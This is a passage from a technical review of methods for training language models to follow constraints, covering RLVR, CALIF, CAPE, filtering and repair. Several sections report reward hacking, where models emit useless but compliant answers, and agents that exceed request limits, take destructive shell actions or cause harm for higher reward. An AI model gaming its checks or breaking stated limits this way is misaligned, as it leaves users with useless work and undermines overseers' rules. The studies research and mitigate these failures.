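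Transfer is much weaker when the constraints differ in kind. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask models to write a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. One section of an article on ice hockey, for example, has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the world championships began. Training on IFTrain, where every constraint applies to the whole answer and none concerns its content, barely improved scores on these tasks and lowered scores on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with requirements written by experts. Training on section-level tasks with content requirements greatly improved scores on the paper's benchmark without lowering AdvancedIF scores. The mixed training of Chang and colleagues raised their model's AdvancedIF score from 45.5% to 62.9%, so reinforcement learning can improve performance on expert-written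 requirements when the reward covers more than format.

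## What the reward leaves out

When a reward covers only part of what developers want, a model can improve on that part and get worse at the rest, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded only for meeting constraints can learn to give compliant answers that are useless. If the reward measures only whether the task was completed, the model can learn to do the task well but in ways the constraints forbid.

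### Compliant answers with little content

Yoon and colleagues asked a model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before RLVR, the model wrote a three-sentence explanation that met the constraint. After RLVR, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint. Another prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model put "!?!?" in front of the four terms but defined none of them.

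The researchers trained five models with GRPO: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B. Each training prompt had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. On IFBench, the average share of prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated how well each answer served the request. The average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with declines in all five models.

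Publicly released models show the same pattern. In all three Olmo 3 pairs compared, the checkpoint after RLVR met more constraints than the DPO checkpoint before it but gave worse answers. These pairs alone can't establish that the constraint reward caused the decline, and are weaker evidence than the five controlled runs, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a constraint can rule out the best answer, but this cannot explain the whole decline. On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, the rating still fell by an average of 1.26 points, even though the model had complied with better answers before training. On prompts that went from fail to pass, it fell by 2.05 points. Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where training also brought the largest gain in compliance and made answers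 much shorter.

### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward omits. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every answer. The checker's verdict stands in for the first term, which measures whether the answer meets the constraints. Nothing in the reward corresponds to log p(y | x), which measures how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. The answer "config" would be very unlikely in that case.

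One remedy, adding a bonus that grows with this likelihood, created a new form of reward hacking. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, and its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens.

The researchers' own method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting checkpoint answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The same checkpoint then computes the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The value for the constrained answer, ℓ₀, is normally the lower limit, and the value for the unconstrained answer, ℓ₁, is the upper limit. During training, an answer with value ℓ that meets a share r of its constraints gets a reward of

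- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- r + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint;
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.8. A fully compliant answer with a value of −5, such as a bare list of names, gets a reward of 1. One with a value of −1.2 gets 1.1, and one with a value of −0.5, such as a string of repeated phrases, gets 0. The 0.1 bonus can have a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight answers in a group comply, and four score 1.1 while the other four score 1, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. The bonus matters much less in a group where some answers fail the check.

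Across the five models, CALIF lowered the average violation rate on IFBench prompts from 73.0% to 65.4% and kept quality at 4.59. Training on the checker alone had lowered the violation rate to 55.1%, so CALIF gave up more than half of the gain in compliance.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show where that compliance went.

| Training | Prompts passed | Answer quality (1–10) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
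| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker's reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker's reward with a growing likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Removing the lower limit brought back all the lost compliance, along with the very short answers. Much of the compliance CALIF gave up was therefore probably of the "config" kind. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model did not achieve the same balance. When that penalty was large enough to restore the original quality, the model passed only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training.

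CALIF also improved results on three benchmarks that use written rubrics to assess a wider range of requirements. It beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone did so in 14. The checker-only models beat CALIF in four comparisons, all of them on format constraints, which most resemble the training data.

Other remedies use a second model to judge the answers. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) checks whether an answer fulfils the intent of the instruction and adds trip wires that detect attempts to exploit the checker. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus for answers that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. With Tülu 3, the resulting answers scored slightly higher for quality than CALIF's (5.43 against 5.23) but passed less often (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge used the same instructions as the final quality assessment, which may have raised the quality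 score. CALIF needs no additional model, because GRPO training often keeps the reference model available already.

### Reward hacking in a corporate model

The technology company T-Tech had the same problem while building a model for its own staff. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) reports that the finished model handles 116 million requests a month from over 200 internal applications. Errors in following instructions or formats made up 37.9% of the failures the developers analysed in earlier traffic, so they trained specifically on constraints, mostly in Russian.

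DPO, tried first on an 8-billion-parameter model, made answers about 1.5 times as long and did not improve compliance. On a Russian version of IFEval, the model met 76.5% of individual constraints after SFT and 75.0% after DPO.

GRPO with a reward from a checker quickly raised measured compliance, but answers became much shorter. In one example, the system prompt required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would be expected to have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote the seven letters on seven lines and never gave the answer, 50.

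The developers tried length penalties, a stronger pull towards the reference model and a model judge. The best results came from adding a reward model like those used in RLHF. If V is the checker's reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1, if V is positive and S is above a threshold;
- V − 0.5, if V is positive and S is at or below the threshold;
- V, if V is zero or negative.

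If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a good compliant answer gets 2, a poor compliant one gets 0.5, and any failing answer gets 0. An answer containing only the acrostic's seven letters would still score higher than a full answer that broke the acrostic, but lower than a full answer that kept it.

Pyatkin and colleagues had used a similar reward with one fixed threshold. Tsymboi and colleagues instead set each prompt's threshold to the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. Some prompts allow higher scores than others, so with a fixed threshold, an empty answer to an easy prompt might pass and a good answer to a hard one might fail.

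With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model met 80.2% of constraints, 5.2 points more than after DPO. But the original Qwen3-8B had met 78.6% before SFT lowered its score, so the whole process gained only 1.6 points on this test.

A different omission appeared when the developers trained the model to call tools. The reward was 1 for exactly the right call, or for making no call when the correct response was text. Most training examples required a call, so the model learned to make one in unclear cases. The developers kept the same reward but changed the data. They took existing examples, removed the tool the model needed and made a refusal the correct response. On a test where no available tool was suitable, the 32-billion-parameter model responded correctly 88.5% of the time when trained with these examples and 78.3% without them.

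These rewards also interfered with one another when combined in a single run, so the developers trained three separate models, for constraints, tool calls and general conversation, and merged their weights. But the merged model scored 79.9% on the Russian IFEval, compared with 82.7% for the constraint model alone.

### Good work done in a forbidden way

In the experiments so far, the checker measured the constraint. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies tasks where the reward accurately measures useful work but doesn't measure whether the agent follows a constraint on how to do it. In one set of tasks, the agent completes jobs using local computation and requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service accepts more, so the agent can complete more jobs and earn a higher reward by exceeding the limit.

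Shen kept only tasks where the agent could reach the basic goal within the rules and at least one run that broke the rules earned more than every run that followed them. Shen calls a violation profitable if it earns more than the best compliant run could.

Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One received only the reward for work, and the other received the same reward minus 1 if the run contained any violation. Both had the rules in their instructions. Shen then tested each version on 24 tasks, twice with a restricted allowance and twice with a wider one. A work score of 1 means that the agent completed everything.

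| Measure | Before training | Reward for work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Restricted: runs with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: work completed | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Wider: runs that lawfully used the extra allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wider: work completed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

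Rewarding only completed work nearly tripled the violation rate, although it also made the model more productive. A developer who looked only at completed work would see steady progress. The penalty lowered the violation rate to less than a third of its starting value. The model still used the wider allowance when it had permission, so it had learned to adjust to the stated limit rather than simply becoming reluctant to make requests. These figures come from one training run of each kind.

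The penalty must exceed the reward gained by breaking the rule. If the best violating run earns 0.9 before the penalty and the best compliant run earns 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 gives the compliant run the higher reward. Because the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, it doesn't discourage further violations in a run that already contains one.

The penalty was also much less effective when added late than when used from the start. In a separate experiment, Shen first trained a model on work alone and then added the penalty. On the request tasks, 71% of its restricted runs still contained a violation, compared with 92% for a model that continued without the penalty.

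Profitable violations also spread when most training tasks offered no incentive to break the rules. After equal amounts of training, 18.8% of restricted runs contained a profitable violation when a quarter of the training tasks offered an incentive, compared with 81.3% when all of them did. But with longer training, the rate for the model trained with incentives in a quarter of tasks reached 97.9%.

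The compliance learned in training carried over to some new rules. In one test, the agent had to publish a product with up-to-date evidence and approval, and the requirements changed while it worked. It completed 89.1% of runs without a violation after training with the penalty, 53.1% after training on work alone and 67.2% before training. The benefit was much smaller when the task also involved changing permissions for an outside supplier, where the figures were 56.3%, 45.3% and 42.2%, in the same order.

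### Whether breaking the rule pays

An earlier study appears to contradict Shen's result. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,418 prompts asking for hate speech, dangerous advice or other harmful content, before and after RLVR on maths or code. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). In two models trained with SFT on worked solutions, it rose by an average of 24.8 points.

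Individual runs varied around the average. On the largest set of prompts, the harmful share fell from 62.6% to 38.0% in one run that started from a maths model with weak safeguards. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. The two SFT models trained from the same checkpoint reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so RLVR still raised the harmful share much less than SFT did.

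Cho and colleagues also give a theory that helps to reconcile their result with Shen's. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies the old probability of each kind of answer by exp(g/β) and rescales the results, where g is the expected reward and β sets the pull towards the reference model. With w = exp(g/β), the share of safe answers changes by

Cov(safety, w) / average of w,

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's answers. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers does not change. If unsafe answers earn more, it falls.

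Suppose a quarter of a model's runs break a rule and β is 0.1. If violating and compliant runs both receive a reward of 0.7, the share of violating runs stays at 25%. If violating runs receive 1 instead, each becomes e³ ≈ 20 times as likely relative to a compliant run, and the share rises to 87%. If a penalty of 1 is then subtracted from each violating run's reward, the share falls to about 0.03%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so only the direction of these changes is informative.

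Writing hate speech never helped a model solve a maths problem in Cho's experiments, while exceeding the allowance earned more reward in Shen's, so the theory predicts both results. But Cho and colleagues also tested behaviour far from the training tasks, whereas Shen tested the same kind of task used in training, so the comparison alone cannot show that the incentive caused the different results.

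A small experiment by Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, isolates the incentive. A model repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one that ends in catastrophe 10% of the time. GRPO trained the model to choose the safe option when the risky one never turned out better, and the risky option when it usually did. This supports the incentive explanation, at least in a setting much simpler than a real task.

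### Rare harm and rules that don't affect success

Penalising harm does not always remove the incentive to risk it. Dong and colleagues also trained agents on tasks where a direct action usually works but occasionally causes harm because of a hidden fact, such as a customer having withdrawn permission. The agent can avoid the harm by checking first, but checking slightly reduces its reward every time. Although the reward penalised harm, GRPO made the agents less safe. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the hazardous cases before training and 86.3% afterwards. Multiplying the penalty by four or eight did not solve the problem.

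GRPO's rescaling explains why. Suppose four of eight runs check first and earn 0.9, and four act directly and earn 1. The checking runs get an advantage of −1, and the penalty for harm has no effect because no run caused any. If one of the direct runs causes harm and earns −1, its advantage is −2.64, while the checking runs get +0.31 and the successful direct runs +0.47. If the harmful run earns −8 instead, its advantage is −2.65, and the others get +0.36 and +0.40. A penalty eight times as large hardly changes the update. Shen's penalty worked better, probably because the instructions stated the limit and every violation was penalized, whereas here most direct actions receive no penalty.

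Dong and colleagues' alternative, TAP, gives the worst runs in each group exponentially more weight. It reduced harm to zero in Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, but only from 34.4% to 27.9% in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On a second benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of hazardous cases before training and still did in 66.5% after.

Removing the incentive to break a rule also does not teach a model to follow it. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on tasks with rules that do not determine success, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on success broke these rules in nearly every run. This is consistent with Cho's theory, which predicts no change from the starting model, so any existing violations would remain. The rules may also be less neutral than they appear, since shortcuts often speed up a task, as Li and Shi note.

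One remedy penalizes the specific action that breaks a rule and rescales this penalty separately from the reward for success, so that neither signal overwhelms the other. In tests with real shell commands, Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.66 destructive actions per run when trained with this penalty, compared with 3.71 when trained on success alone. It completed 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it. That difference is well within the variation between seeds, but with so few successes the test could hardly detect a loss of ability.

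The penalty worked only when combined with a reward for success. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero with every seed, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Their full method also rewards the compliant action, such as checking a precondition, and begins with a few demonstrations of it. Without these additions, the agents did not reliably complete tasks while following the rules.

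## Filtering, correcting and retraining

A checker can lower the violation rate without supplying a reward. A developer can run it on several answers and return one that passes, fine-tune the model on answers that passed, or repair answers that failed and fine-tune on the repaired versions.

### Choosing a passing answer at run time

In best-of-N filtering, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns one that passes the check. The model doesn't change. Ball tested this with eight answers per prompt on arithmetic, code safety and citations. The starting checkpoint broke a constraint in 35.1% of outputs on average across these tasks. If the eight attempts failed independently at that rate, all eight would fail on 0.351⁸ ≈ 0.02% of prompts. The reported violation rate after filtering is 4.5%, about 200 times as high.

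The most likely explanation is that failures cluster on certain prompts. A model that always fails on 4.5% of prompts and fails 32% of the time on the rest would still have an overall violation rate of 35.1%. After eight attempts per prompt, violations would remain on 4.5% of prompts, nearly all of them prompts where the model never succeeds, and eighty attempts would do no better.

Checker error could also produce a figure of this size. In the earlier notation, where v is the true violation rate, s the share of violations caught and c the share of compliant outputs passed, the violation rate among answers that pass is

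(1 − s)v / [(1 − s)v + c(1 − v)].

With v at 35.1% and c at 1, a checker that missed 8.7% of violations would give a rate of 4.5% even if the attempts were independent. N does not appear in the formula, so more attempts cannot lower this rate. But this explanation holds only if a more accurate checker measured the final answers, because the filtering checker would normally miss the same violations again. Ball also does not say what the system returns when all eight answers fail, which affects how those prompts count.

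When a checker misses some violations, they make up a larger share of the answers that pass on hard prompts, where the model rarely complies. Suppose a checker misses 5% of violations and passes every compliant answer. If the model complies 65% of the time, 2.6% of the answers that pass are violations, but if it complies 5% of the time, nearly half are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this problem with a mix of easy and hard tasks.

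In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts reviewed maths solutions that had passed the check. They rejected 28% when the model needed only two attempts to produce both a pass and a fail, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Two model judges rejected only 24.4% and 12.6% of the solutions in the five-to-eight-attempt group, so they missed many of the solutions the experts had rejected.

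Running a model judge several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of answers are right, and the judge passes 90% of those however many times it is run. Most of the wrong answers pass on three calls out of four. A single call passes 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many calls passes 60%, because an answer that passes on most calls almost always wins the vote. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

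### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents some violations during generation. Before each token, a program identifies the tokens that could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. Ball cites an OpenAI test of how well models follow complex JSON schemas, which specify the fields an output must contain. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40%, while a 2024 version of GPT-4o with OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature scored 100%.

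The guarantee covers only the form of an output, not its content. A calculator call with 7.1 is as well formed as one with 7.095, and a citation to an invented paper can have a title, an author and a year in the right fields. A model that has learned the format perfectly can still often get the content wrong. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) trained a model that put all 80 of its test plans in the required format, but only 57 worked.

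### Fine-tuning on passing answers

Salas's model learned through rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model samples several answers to each prompt, the checker discards the failures, and SFT trains the model on the rest.

Salas tested Qwen3-14B on rearranging five or six blocks after something had changed partway through a plan. A program simulated each plan to check whether it reached the goal. Using long reasoning and up to eight attempts per problem, the model found valid plans for 24 of 32 training problems. Salas then fine-tuned the same model to produce those 24 plans without reasoning. On 80 new problems, the number of valid plans it produced without reasoning rose from one to 57. The original model with reasoning produced 30 and used about 86 times as many tokens. Eight more training runs with different seeds each resulted in between 45 and 70 valid plans. Fine-tuning on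 a few checked examples can therefore make a model succeed much more often, at least on one narrow type of problem.

Having the checker choose the training plans mattered less than expected. When Salas let the model choose which of its own plans to train on instead, the results over eight seeds were not reliably worse. But 13 of the 24 problems had only one candidate plan, so the two training sets could differ in at most 11 examples.

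Checking matters more when many of the candidates are wrong. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) trained a model on questions about images that it had previously got wrong. A wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure, so wrong labels accumulate among the failures, and an audit of 100 failures found 37. Training without screening lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 80.8%, while training with screening resulted in accuracy 11.6 points higher than training without it. For code, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 5,000 solutions that had passed strong tests reduced first-attempt success less than fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions, and improved success within five or ten attempts.

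Even with a perfect checker, most of the answers that pass come from easy prompts. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on problems that require filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers and then computing a result such as their sum. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 answers to each of 100 training prompts, 34 of which were hard for it. Of the 7,961 correct answers Chaudhry kept, only 595 came from the hard prompts, and five prompts had no correct answers.

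Fine-tuning on these answers raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8% with the same prompts and the same number of sampled answers. On the hardest third of the test, the original model scored 29.0%, models fine-tuned on its answers scored at most 29.7%, and GRPO reached 58.0%. Repeating the process three times, with new answers from the latest model each time, recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead in a version limited to prompts the model sometimes solved. Chaudhry did not try limiting the number of answers per prompt, which might have recovered more. The same bias towards easy cases may partly explain why Yu's agent still broke rules in 28.8% of runs after fine-tuning on its own successful runs that followed the rules.

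### The CAPE loop

Ball's system, CAPE (Capability Achievement via Policy Execution), adds repair to this process. For the calculator rule, it works as follows.

1. An engineer writes the rule as code: the number in a calculator call must equal the number just computed. The rule language allows arithmetic, comparisons and counting, but it is restricted so that every check finishes and always gives the same verdict on the same record.
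2. The model answers a prompt. It works out that 4.73 × 1.5 = 7.095, then passes 7.1 to the calculator.
3. A second model, the extractor, turns the answer into a structured record of its calculations, tool calls, claims, citations and code.
4. A program applies the rule to the record. It reports a violation, with 7.095 as the expected value and 7.1 as the actual one.
5. A repair replaces 7.1 with 7.095, and the system extracts and checks the answer again.
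6. If the repaired answer passes, it joins the training set with its prompt. If it fails, the system drops it. Answers that passed the first time join unchanged.

After going through all the prompts, the system fine-tunes the model on this set, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

The rule is applied to an extracted record, so an extraction error can make its verdict wrong. Ball puts the extraction error at 3.2% for the best single extractor and 1.4% for several models combined. The second check also uses extraction, so it can repeat the first check's mistake.

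CAPE repairs outputs in three ways. When the record contains the right value, as with 7.095, it applies an exact patch, which succeeds 99.7% of the time. When something is missing, such as a question at the end of a support conversation about whether the customer is satisfied, it inserts a template, which succeeds 97.3% of the time. When the meaning has to change, a model rewrites the passage with instructions to alter as little as possible, which succeeds 94.6% of the time.

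Rewriting is riskiest because a model may solve the problem afresh instead of editing the answer. For example, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a repair model on 935 problems to fix wrong solutions and leave correct ones alone, but the model fixed five solutions and broke 26. CAPE avoids some of this damage by repairing only failed answers and checking the results, but it checks them only against the written rules.

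Repairs are most valuable on prompts where every sampled answer fails, because GRPO gets no signal from such a group and rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no answers to train on. If a model rounds the number in 99 of 100 attempts at a prompt, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, but correcting the number in any one of them produces a compliant example. A repair requires the right value. A program can copy 7.095 from the record, but it cannot work out which real paper a model should have cited instead of an invented one.

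### What a patch can teach wrongly

Suppose the model writes "I'll round this to 7.1" before the call. The patch changes the number in the call but leaves that sentence. SFT raises the probability of every token in the response, so the model learns to say it will round as well as to pass on 7.095. At run time, it may write the same sentence and then round the number. Any result derived from 7.1 later in the answer also needs to be recalculated.

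A patch can even reinforce a mistake. If the model had miscalculated the product as 7.059 and then passed on 7.1, the patch would change 7.1 to 7.059, and the model would train on a wrong product.

Rao and colleagues use a test that could catch the rounding problem. They remove the final answer from a repaired solution, have the model complete the solution from the reasoning alone, and discard the repair if the model doesn't reach the right answer. In the calculator example, this would mean hiding the call and discarding the repair if the model wrote 7.1 again.

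*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) repairs the first wrong decision and deletes everything after it, so that no later text is inconsistent with the repair. The repair may use only facts available at that point. In one example, a model answering customers of a food-delivery platform told a customer that the food was still being prepared, when the only information available was that a courier had not picked up the order. The repair could remove this claim, but it could not add an order status that appeared later, because that would train the model to state facts it had not been given.

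### Tests of training on repaired answers

Other researchers' results suggest that training on repaired outputs can help, but plain SFT on them often fails. When both of a model's attempts at a maths problem were wrong, Rao and colleagues gave it a failed attempt and the correct answer and asked for a corrected solution. SFT on the corrected solutions alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks from 17.9% to 11.0%. The score rose to 22.2% when they instead used DPO, pairing each correction as the chosen answer with the failed attempt as the rejected one, alongside ordinary pairs.

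DPO on two attempts per problem produced most of that gain without any repairs, reaching 21.7%. Adding repairs improved on this kind of DPO by 0.8 and 0.9 points in two Qwen3 models. The failed attempt was important for making good repairs. When the model received only the correct answer, the final score was 18.0%.

Jiang and colleagues compared training methods on the same 280 repairs. They started from a model that handled 95.2% of simulated customer cases correctly and had confirmed errors in 4.1% of its conversations.

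| Training on the repairs | Cases handled correctly | Conversations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 95.2% | 4.1% |
| SFT | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 2.0% |

After SFT, the model made tool calls without stopping, so it never reached the full test. After DPO, it handed customers to a human in the first turn, which left few opportunities for errors, so choosing by error rate alone would have favored the DPO version.

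In self-distillation, the model writes a new reply at the point of its earlier mistake. A frozen copy of the model, which also receives the diagnosis and the repair, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards these. Parts of the reply that the repair doesn't affect therefore change very little. The number of conversations with errors fell from about 23 to 11 out of 559, but these counts are small, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

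In a small pilot with a similar result, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced some or all of the self-distillation updates with SFT on checked corrections to about 100 maths or reasoning questions. All the resulting models were worse at recovering from an error than the model trained with self-distillation alone.

None of these experiments uses CAPE's training method. Ball mixes repaired answers with answers that already passed and uses at least 20,000 training prompts for each of the three tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that SFT was stable on a dataset about fifty times larger than their set of repairs, so the size and variety of Ball's data may prevent a similar collapse.

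### Running costs

Writing eight answers takes eight times as much computation as writing one. A system could instead write one answer at a time and stop when one passes. In the earlier example, with 4.5% of prompts impossible and a 32% failure rate on the rest, it would need about 1.8 answers per prompt on average, though users with difficult prompts would wait longer.

Extraction costs 2 to 4 cents per answer by Ball's figures, so checking eight answers costs 16 to 32 cents per prompt, and stopping at the first answer that passes costs about 4 to 7 cents. Training on 10,000 examples, including extraction, costs $8,200 to $12,400. Checking eight answers every time would exceed that after roughly 26,000 to 78,000 prompts, and stopping early would do so after about 120,000 to 350,000. Writing the rules, which both methods need, costs another $2,000 to $4,000 by Ball's figures. If a few lines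 of code can check the raw output, as in a search for eval(), checking costs almost nothing and filtering stays cheaper over more prompts.

A developer can also filter a trained model's answers. Ball reports a violation rate of 2.5% after the CAPE loop. At that rate, the system would need a second answer for only about one prompt in 40.

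## One experiment that compares all the methods

To test the CAPE loop, Ball also trained the same starting checkpoint with preference optimisation, written principles and reinforcement learning, and counted how often each version broke the same rules. Most researchers compare only two or three methods at a time, so Ball's table is unusually useful for ranking them, though it is also unusually hard to check.

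### Tasks and training

In the arithmetic task, the model solves maths problems from two public collections, GSM8K and MATH, and has to pass exact values to a calculator. In the code task, it writes Python for problems from MBPP and HumanEval. Ball added synthetic examples with unsafe patterns such as eval() and SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user's input run as a database command. In the citation task, the model receives Wikipedia passages with each question and has to cite one of them for every factual claim in its answer. The task therefore tests whether the model attributes claims to supplied documents, not whether it invents papers from memory.

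Ball used 24,000 training examples for arithmetic and 20,000 each for code and citations, and kept another 8,000 for validation and testing. Every trained version received about 36 hours of computation on eight GPUs. Equal computation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm that Ball used, has to use some of that time to generate new answers, whereas DPO can train on pairs prepared in advance. The 36 hours also exclude the work of human labellers.

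The table shows the percentage of outputs that broke a rule. Ball ran CAPE twice, once with an open-weight model as the extractor and once with Claude Opus 4.5, which was a frontier model at the time.

| Training | Source of the signal | Arithmetic | Code | Citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | 31.4 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| DPO on human labels | Majority of five people | 10.2 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
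| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | Correct final result | 8.9 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| General principles | 16 principles from Anthropic | 7.8 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Specific principles | The rules in words | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on each rule | The rules as code | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DPO on checker labels | The rules as code | 4.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Correction, open extractor | The rules as code | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
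| Correction, frontier extractor | The rules as code | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three tasks, apart from one tie in arithmetic. Their rank depends mainly on whether the training signal came from the rules that Ball later used for scoring. Using those rules lowered the violation rate by 56% within DPO, 47% within reinforcement learning and 26% within principle-based training. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. Reinforcement learning on each rule, DPO on checker labels and correction with the open extractor all ended within 0.6 points of one another.

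The table doesn't include putting the rules in the prompt, which requires no training. Ball tested this on four other constraints and reports that it removed 40% to 60% of violations. A reduction of that size from 35.1% would leave 14% to 21%, not far above the result of DPO on human labels. CAPE did much better than prompting on those four constraints. For example, the model went outside a hospital's list of approved drugs in 12.3% of outputs with prompting and 1.1% after CAPE. For rules on escalating a customer's case, the violation rate was 34.7% with prompting and 4.2% after CAPE.

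### What the correction loop adds

Ball's main result is that CAPE with the frontier extractor leaves 81% fewer violations than DPO on human labels, a difference of 10.6 points. The table allows a rough breakdown of this difference. Replacing human labels with checker labels in DPO accounts for 7.3 points, or about 69%. Replacing DPO with correction, using the open extractor, accounts for another 0.2. The remaining 3.1 come with the change from the open extractor to Claude.

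Some of the 7.3 points may have a different cause. Ball calls the version with checker labels "Iterative DPO", which suggests that the model wrote new answers for labelling as training went on. Training on new pairs could improve results regardless of where the labels come from. The 0.2-point gap is too small to count as a real difference. Correction with the open extractor had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across five training seeds. Even if the test used all 8,000 held-out examples, sampling error alone would give the gap a margin of about 0.7 points.

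Ball interprets the same figures differently. Ball compares DPO on checker labels (5.8%) with CAPE using Claude (2.5%) and attributes the whole 57% reduction to the correction loop, because both methods use the same verdicts. This holds only if the DPO labels also came from records that Claude extracted. Ball calls the two signals identical, but CAPE was run with two extractors, and the list of methods doesn't say which one DPO used. Correction accounts for 3.3 points if DPO used Claude, but only 0.2 points if it used the open extractor, in which case Ball has not isolated the effect of correction.

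The choice of extractor matters a great deal within CAPE. Ball fitted a curve to the violation rate during training and estimated that it would level off at 5.2% with the open extractor and 2.3% with Claude. With a tenth of the training data, the Claude version reached 4.8%, lower than the open version reached with all the data. These results suggest that a DPO or reinforcement learning run with the weaker extractor would have been at a serious disadvantage, but they don't show which extractor those runs used.

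Better extraction could also improve the score without improving the model, because an extractor processes the test outputs before the rules are applied. Ball does not specify which extractor produced the final scores. If Ball tested each CAPE version with the extractor used in its training, and the open extractor wrongly failed three more of every 100 compliant outputs than Claude did, two equally good models would differ by about three points, nearly the whole observed gap. Scoring both models with the same extractor would avoid this difference. Such false alarms would also keep the measured violation rate above zero, however much the model was trained.

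Another possibility is that Claude helped write the training data. Some repairs need a model to rewrite a passage, and Ball does not name that model. If Claude did the rewriting in one version and the open model in the other, part of the 3.1 points would come from imitating a stronger writer.

The most informative missing control is SFT only on answers that passed the first time, with the same extractor and algorithm as CAPE. CAPE also trains on repaired answers, so this control would measure what the repairs add. Comparing CAPE with DPO or reinforcement learning doesn't isolate that effect, because the algorithm changes too. Without repairs, the first round would have about a third less data, but this should matter little, since the violation rate rose by only 0.4 points when Ball halved the data for the full method.

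### General and specific principles

The violation rate was 10.1% with general principles and 7.5% with specific ones. Specific principles reduced violations by 33% in arithmetic, 26% in code and 19% in citations. That order makes sense if specific wording helps most when it leaves the critic with a simple check. In arithmetic, the critic can compare the number computed with the number in a calculator call, but judging whether a claim needs a citation, and whether it has a suitable one, takes more interpretation.

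However, the two sets of principles differed in subject as well as in detail. Bai and colleagues wrote Anthropic's original 16 principles to make answers less harmful. A vaguer version of "pass the exact number to the calculator" would be "be accurate", not "do not be harmful". The 2.6-point gap therefore combines the benefit of specific wording with the benefit of addressing the task at all.

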